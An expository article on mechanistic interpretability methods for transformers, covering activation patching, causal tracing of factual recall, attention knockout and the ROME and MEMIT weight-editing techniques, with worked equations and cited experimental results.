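# Studying Transformer Mechanisms: Interventions on Large Pretrained Models and Controlled Ablations in Small Ones

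## Two ways of studying what happens inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers choose its architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the steps it uses to compute those probabilities. Training determines those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the trained model.

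Researchers study what happens inside a transformer in two main ways. Some take a model already trained on large amounts of natural text, change something inside it and measure how the output changes. Others choose a task and data, train their own model (usually a small one), and remove one part at a time or hold it fixed. Both groups use much the same tools but get different kinds of answers.

### The parts of a transformer

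A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its result back by addition. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for one token at layer l as follows:

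h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. The starting vector h(0) is the embedding, which also carries the token's position. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last gives the final vector as the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP has added on the way. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

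The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can remove one term and see what changes. But each layer computes its term from the stream at that point, so removing an early term also changes the later terms that depend on it.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information from these positions into the current one. Different weight matrices determine which positions a head draws from and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

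The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to the neurons and projects the result back to the stream's original size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

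The best-known type of attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B, so given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no familiar phrases that could help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

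In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, it takes two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence such as "cat sat … cat". A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. At the second "cat", the induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the "sat" that followed the first "cat", and copies it towards the output. One-layer models have no induction heads, because an earlier layer must add the previous-token information before a head can use it to find a match.

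### Why watching is not enough

The simplest way to study a model is to run it and record its activations, the values its parts compute for a given input. A researcher might notice that one head attends strongly to people's names. Or they might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the recorded values. If the probe predicts well, the property can be decoded from the activations. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that later layers may never use that information. It may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

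Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. They write that "mechanistic," in its narrow technical sense, requires a causal claim. Such claims are easier to test in neural networks than in brains, because a researcher can change any part of a network and run it again.

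A deliberate change of this sort is an intervention. Let M be some measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The effect of a part S on an input x is then:

effect(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S's activation replaced)

The result of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is easy to do but hard to justify. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) remark in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and a model may fail simply because its heads never output zero during training. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset, which removes whatever is particular to the input and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the part's activation on another input, so the replacement is at least a value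 the model really produces.

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, a more general method in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one part (say, the output of a single MLP layer) replaced by its saved Louvre value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows in which layers that information affects the output.

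The two prompts share a language, a grammar and a type of question, so patching does not reveal parts of the model that handle only those things. This makes patching precise but narrow, because a result holds only for the difference between the chosen prompts. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to study factual recall, is a similar method, but it corrupts the subject of the prompt with random noise.

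### Necessary and sufficient

An experimenter can patch in either direction, and the two directions support different claims. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether a part of the model is necessary for the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Corrupting one part in a clean run and restoring one part in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions about which parts matter, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose part C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it correct signals. Corrupting A alone breaks the answer, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong. If C instead needs only one correct signal, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still supplies one, while restoring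 A alone recovers the answer. Anyone who tested this second network only by corrupting parts one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

Real transformers contain this kind of redundancy. Researchers have found backup heads that take over when the head that normally does the work is disabled. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later parts compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does little.

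Calling a component "sufficient" can also be misleading. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A first-layer head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run brings back "Prize" even though the head's output is still corrupted, because the clean value already reflects what the head copied. This doesn't show that the neuron does the job alone. Barez and colleagues define a stricter sufficiency score, computed by leaving the candidate parts running and replacing the activations of everything else. The neuron on its own would fail that test because nothing would supply it with "Nobel".

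### What separates the two approaches

We can classify most of these experiments by who chose the training data, whether the change comes during or after training, and whether anyone knows the right answer beforehand.

A pretrained model has broad abilities and has not been simplified for study, but someone else chose its training data, which is usually too large to inspect. When an attention head does something interesting, it is therefore hard to say which texts produced that behaviour, or whether the test prompts resemble passages the model has memorised. In a controlled setup, the researcher can vary the data and train again.

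An ablation after training shows what the finished model relies on, while an ablation during training shows what the model needs in order to learn, and the model may learn to compensate for the missing part. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ablated during training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained models from scratch on a public text collection and changed only the training loss, leaving out every token that completed a word pair already seen in the context. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss, and with them most of the reward for the copying that induction heads do.

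After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, against 93.7 per cent for a normally trained one. A comparison model that skipped equally many tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the amount of missing training signal did not cause the drop. Models trained in the altered way still learned to answer from examples in the prompt when the answer itself did not appear there, as in naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. This ability can therefore develop while copying is weak, though an ordinary model, with its full set of induction heads, may still use them for such tasks.

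*Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, argues that most mechanistic work describes finished models and neglects how the structures it finds arose. Its example is selectivity, the tendency of some units to respond to one class of input. Selectivity had seemed a promising way to understand how networks work, but it turned out to be left over from early training. Barez and colleagues warn of the opposite error, since an explanation validated at one point in training may not hold at another.

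A pretrained model has no known correct explanation to check against, so a researcher who claims that a fact depends on particular layers can only test the claim with a second method. If somebody wrote the model's computation by hand, researchers can check an explanation against it directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a circuit-finding tool whose developers ran it on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. The paper also sees a risk that researchers who rely on a few well-studied networks may end up with true statements about those networks but little of practical use. Evidence that results from toy models apply to larger ones is thin in places. For the small arithmetic models that suddenly begin to generalise late in training, Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown the quantitative conclusions to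 transfer directly to large-scale language model training.

The distinction between pretrained and controlled models does not depend on size. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use constantly, has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million weights. It is small by current standards, but it is a pretrained model that the researchers studying it did not design. The main controlled models of Şahin and colleagues have a billion weights, about eight times as many. A supplementary pair has 2.8 billion, more than the 1.5 billion of GPT-2 XL, the pretrained model in which Meng and colleagues traced facts. Control also comes in degrees. Şahin and colleagues chose which tokens counted towards the loss, but they used natural text and, like anyone else, had no ground-truth description of its contents.

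### A ladder of claims

Comparing such different experiments requires a common standard. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks five types of claim from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role.

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head continues repeated patterns. If the head's activity rises wherever text repeats, that is a correlation. If a probe can read the expected next token from the head's output, the token is decodable. If ablating the head makes the model worse at repeated text, that is an intervention effect. To be convincing, the drop should be larger than the drop from ablating randomly chosen heads, measured on examples that were not used to select the head. The head makes a specific causal contribution if ablating it hurts pattern-copying more than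 an unrelated task such as arithmetic. To establish a mechanistic role, the researcher must show what the head takes in, what it computes and how its output follows from that. Huang classifies the result of a head-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small as an intervention effect, and asks for further evidence, such as activation patching, before anyone says what the heads compute.

The ladder doesn't distinguish necessity from sufficiency, so two results at the same level can mean different things. It also ranks claims about one trained model at a time, so the same hypothesis can rank at different levels in different models. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more preceding text. They rated their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where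 they could ablate heads and work out the mechanism from the weights. They rated it medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. Correlational evidence is the lowest level on Huang's scale.

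## Causal tracing: restoring activations in a pretrained model

A GPT model reliably completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the answer has to come from the weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find which internal activations matter most for recalling such facts. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

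### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at every token and layer, and notes the probability of the correct answer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The model still receives "is in downtown" but has lost most of the information about which building the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
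3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The experimenter adds the same noise, but at one token i and one layer l overwrites the hidden state with its saved clean value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of state (i, l) = P(corrupted, with state (i, l) restored) − P(corrupted)

P is the probability of the correct answer. The total effect is how much the noise lowers P, and the indirect effect is how much of that drop the model recovers when one clean state is restored.

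*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for a close variant, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose that restoring some state raised it to 0.500 (an invented figure). The indirect effect of that state would be 0.499, or 54 per cent of the total. Hase and colleagues use this fraction because it makes prompts with different starting probabilities comparable.

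Each restoration tests the state at one token and one layer, so a full trace of this nine-token prompt in a 48-layer model takes 432 restorations. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten noise samples for each prompt.

### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

They ran the procedure on 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

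Restoring a single state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring one clean vector reversed nearly half of the noise's effect.

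A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so Meng and colleagues next restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring either kind in one layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. (These figures are not shares of the 8.7, which came from restoring a single hidden state.) At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

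Individual prompts vary considerably around these averages. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For one about where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no group of MLPs within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing". Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found many whose effects peaked well away from the average site, some in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

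Restoring an early state at the subject's last token could help because later tokens read it directly through attention, or because the MLPs in the following layers process it first. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored the state as before but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this difference between layers. A clean early state therefore helps only if the middle MLPs can process it, and that processing is largely complete by the higher layers.

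From these results, Meng et al. hypothesised that the middle-layer MLPs store facts and recall them when the model processes the subject's last token. Under this hypothesis, each of these MLPs receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs properties of the subject that it has memorised. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single one with a method called ROME.

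### How the answer reaches the last token

Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so it reveals little about the words that specify the requested property. It also does not show how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied both with a method called attention knockout.

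Only attention moves information between tokens, so an experimenter can cut a route by blocking it. An attention head computes its weights as

weights = softmax(scores + M)

where M is a mask, normally used to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Setting the entry of M for a pair of positions to minus infinity makes the weight between them exactly zero, and the softmax shares out the remaining attention among the other positions. Geva and colleagues did this for all heads in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), on about 1,200 prompts per model.

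When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. So information about the relation (the property requested) reaches the last token before information about the subject. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

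They then examined what the subject's vector contains by the time information passes from it to the last token. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and calculated what share of them appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly 50 per cent. The tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

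The right answer is usually not at the top of that list. When attention picked it out, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's final answer as its top-scoring token. In 30.2 per cent of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head already linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. This fits poorly with the view that MLPs store facts and attention merely copies them, although reading intermediate vectors and weights through the vocabulary is only approximate.

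Knockout also has a limitation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, because information may have passed between two positions before the blocked layers. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but does not rule it out.

### How much depends on the set-up

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* corrupted the input with noise, measured effects by probability, and restored MLP activations in windows of ten layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) varied all three choices.

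Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can swap the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects.

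Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from a different task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In GPT-2 small, certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing that "John" with "Mary" keeps the normal pattern but switches the names' roles, so the heads attend mostly to "John". Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than adding noise.

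Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Noise can remove the information that the subject is a building, while a swap removes only the information about which building it is, so a restored state has less to put back after a swap. The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that total effects were too small for useful tracing when they used one standard deviation of noise instead of three.

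The measure changes which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the sum at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect when the effect is measured in probability. When it is measured in logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, the last token's lead nearly disappears with swapped subjects and reverses with noise. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability, depending on the starting point. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, or from 30 to 76 per cent. Probability also cannot fall below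 zero, so once the corruption has brought it close to zero, restoring a part that works against the right answer hardly changes it. Both papers recommend logit difference, but it can also mislead. A corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery.

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of MLP layers together produces a higher peak than restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. Layers in a window may complete a computation that none of them can do alone, and restoring them all keeps corrupted information from entering in between. The 6.6 points for MLPs are therefore the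 effect of restoring ten layers together, not of restoring only the layer at the centre of the window.

### When restoring and cutting disagree

Causal tracing tests whether a part of the model is sufficient for the answer, while knockout tests whether it is necessary. The two can disagree when the model can reach the answer in more than one way.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a similar conflict when they repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect at the subject's last token, as in the original work. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention had the largest effect. But when they restored a hidden state and held the most important attention layers at their corrupted values,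 the effect fell by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they did the same with the MLPs.

Choe and colleagues ran a third test, zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time, and the results again pointed to early attention in Qwen. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, and that the second test failed because information can get around a blocked attention layer. However, the third test used a different measure, the share of the model's top 50 tokens related to the subject, instead of the probability of the right answer.

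All three results would also fit a division of labour between early attention and the MLPs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, recall earlier findings that early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token. If Qwen does this in a few layers, restoring the attention output of those layers would bring back the subject's identity. Cutting attention after restoring a hidden state that already contains the whole name would have little effect, but the MLPs would still be needed. On this reading, early attention is important for recognising the subject, and the experiments don't show that it stores the fact.

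### Traces of newer models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the original noise-based procedure on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model fills in blanked-out tokens over several steps and can use text on both sides of each blank. In all four models, they found the early site at the subject's last token, with MLPs contributing most of the effect. Early attention also contributed in Qwen and Dream, but less. This partly supports the Qwen result of Choe and colleagues, although early attention is a secondary effect in this larger model.

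In an ordinary language model, the subject's last token is the first position that can draw on the whole name, which might be the only reason it matters. In a diffusion model, every position can draw on the whole name, yet the effect still peaks at the subject's last token. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited this pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. The peaks in both diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts to which the paired models gave similar clean probabilities.

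Hochman and colleagues asked more specifically which layers the subject's vector has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 facts per model and replaced activations with those from a prompt about another subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel, instead of adding noise. First they froze the subject's vector after a given layer, so that later layers could add nothing to it. On average, the models still produced the answer when the vector was frozen from about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that was enough to produce the answer, feeding the skipped layers the other subject's activations.

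These sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the sets in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When the search could continue into deeper layers, it found a different working set for about 80 per cent of facts in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues see this as evidence against storage in particular MLP layers. But they note that a layer on such a path may only transform the vector, and that the model may never use the alternative routes in a normal run. Their result is strong evidence against a single necessary layer, but weaker evidence about which weights contain the fact.

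Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an effect found for a whole layer comes from one expert. The experiments restored outputs at the prompt's last token, so the results concern the late site. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51 per cent of the layer's average effect on 128 held-out facts. Restoring that expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the selected expert did worse than other active experts in its layer, but the pair chosen by the router did better on average than other pairs.

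### Carrying a fact and storing it

A trace can show an early site and a late site even when the model isn't recalling a stored fact. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, gave four open models short Python functions in which a comment or name could conflict with the code, and asked what the function would output. They copied hidden states between matched versions that differed in one or two small places. The states that mattered were at the changed words in early layers, at a few tokens in between in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The answer depends on code in the prompt rather than a memorised fact, so the positions that stand out in a trace of hidden states may show only how information about the changed words travels through the model.

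The case for storage in the MLPs depends on the tests that single out MLPs, and these are also inconclusive. Noise removes the subject's identity, so restoring a state that only identified the Space Needle would raise the probability of "Seattle" if later layers could supply the city. Holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values shows that their processing matters, but that processing could include putting the name together as well as retrieving the city. Restoring an MLP's clean output doesn't settle whether that MLP stores the fact either, because the output already reflects computation in earlier layers, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

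Even the claim that a state contains enough information needs care, because restoring it leaves other routes open for information to flow through. Hochman and colleagues kept the subject's vector from the end of a working path and replaced all its earlier states with those of another subject. Llama then lost the right answer for 44.5 per cent of facts and Qwen for 56 per cent, which suggests that information from the earlier layers had also been reaching later tokens directly.

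Hase and colleagues describe causal tracing as a test of where a model's representations carry factual information, and they find that a layer's tracing effect barely predicts how well an edit to that layer will work. A large effect at the last token of "Space Needle" supports the claim that the activation there carries enough information to restore much of the probability of "Seattle", given this prompt, this corruption and the rest of the network. It doesn't show that the layer's weights store the landmark's location.

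## Model editing: what a successful change to the weights shows

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL store the model's facts. If so, correctly rewriting the weights of one of them should make the model output "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes close to doing this. Later experiments have cast doubt on whether a successful edit to an MLP shows that the fact was stored there.

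### One matrix as a memory

ROME edits W, the matrix that maps an MLP's neuron activations to its output. It treats W as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, where the key k is the neuron activations and the value v = Wk is the output.

Suppose the layer already holds many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best least-squares fit to them, the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

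W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Write C for K Kᵀ, which records how heavily the stored keys use each direction in the space of neurons. The editor now wants a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′k = v exactly for one new pair and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible. Minimising the same error under that constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

W′ C = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this becomes

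W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting W′ into W′k = v then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently produces. The denominator is a single number. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

A layer with two neurons and two outputs is enough to see it work. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). Before the edit, Wk is just (0.6, 0.8), so the gap is (−0.6, 0.2). The denominator is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so Λ is also (−0.6, 0.2). Multiplying Λ by kᵀ gives the rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (0.12, 0.16), and adding these to the identity gives

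W′ = rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.12, 1.16)

The new matrix sends k to (0.384 − 0.384, 0.072 + 0.928) = (0, 1), as required. It sends the orthogonal key (0.8, −0.6) to (0.512 + 0.288, 0.096 − 0.696) = (0.8, −0.6), the same output as before.

The edit also changes the outputs for keys that overlap with k. The output for any other key x changes by the gap times (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. For x = (1, 0) that fraction is 0.6, so the output shifts from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.12). The matrix C reduces this side effect in directions that the stored keys use a lot. If C had 1 and 4 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1, the fraction for the heavily used key (0, 1) would fall from 0.8 to 0.38, and the fraction for (1, 0) would rise from 0.6 to 1.15.

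### Finding the key and the value

The stored keys in a real model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the neuron activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. To get the new key, they ran the model on the subject's name and recorded the neuron activations at the name's last token. Those activations depend somewhat on the words before the name, so they averaged the activations over 50 short random openings that the model had generated.

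To find the value, gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the formula above then writes the key and value into W.

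The search scores each candidate value by its effect on the final answer, so v can be any vector that the later layers turn into "Paris". The procedure requires no information about where the model stores "Seattle".

### How well ROME works

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering benchmark. ROME got 99.8 per cent of the edited statements right, about the same as fine-tuning one layer (99.6). It did well on paraphrases, but worse than two competing editors that had been trained on zsRE. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2 per cent before and after the edits, but this is weak evidence of precision because those facts came from a very large pool, and edits are more likely to damage facts about closely related subjects.

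They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the model initially finds unlikely, each with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer remains true. Success on an edited statement means that the new answer is more probable than the old one. For neighbours it means the reverse. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 test records:

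| Editor | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a trained network that predicts the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The other editing methods either failed to apply the new answer to paraphrases or also applied it to neighbouring subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

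Checking only that the new answer is more probable than the old one is a lenient test. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) instead checked whether the generated text contained the new answer. ROME passed this test on 83.7 per cent of 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, whereas Meng and colleagues report 99.9 per cent on the same model by their own measure. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's best-known landmark, which needs a separate edit.

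ROME inserts one fact. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng and others published later in 2022, inserts many at once and spreads the change over several layers. Park and Jo give its update for one layer as

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between the wanted and the current values. The new pairs now compete with the old ones, so MEMIT no longer forces an exact match. With the toy numbers above, this formula would move the output only half way, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.9). With five layers to edit, the first takes a fifth of the total change, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on, with a fresh calculation after each step.

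### Does an edit work best where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position they could compare with their tracing results. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Edits to attention in late layers made the model repeat the new statement without generalising. Meng and colleagues took the match between editing and tracing as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

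That comparison used averages over many facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues made it fact by fact, with the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. If tracing locates a fact, then an edit to a given layer should work better for the facts that have a large tracing effect there. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result as

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

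At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Both together explained 94.8 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

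Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, which leaves few differences between individual facts for the trace to predict. But the result also held for paraphrases and neighbours, for GPT-2 XL and for zsRE. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, each meant to be closer to what tracing measures. For a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, whose correct completion is "Spain", the tasks were:

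- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it produces when noise corrupts the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** lower the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact amplification:** raise the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact forcing:** raise the probability of "Spain" when noise has corrupted the subject, as in causal tracing itself.

They ran these tasks, along with the original one, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for the trace to explain, but the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the trace added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Even there, ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better.

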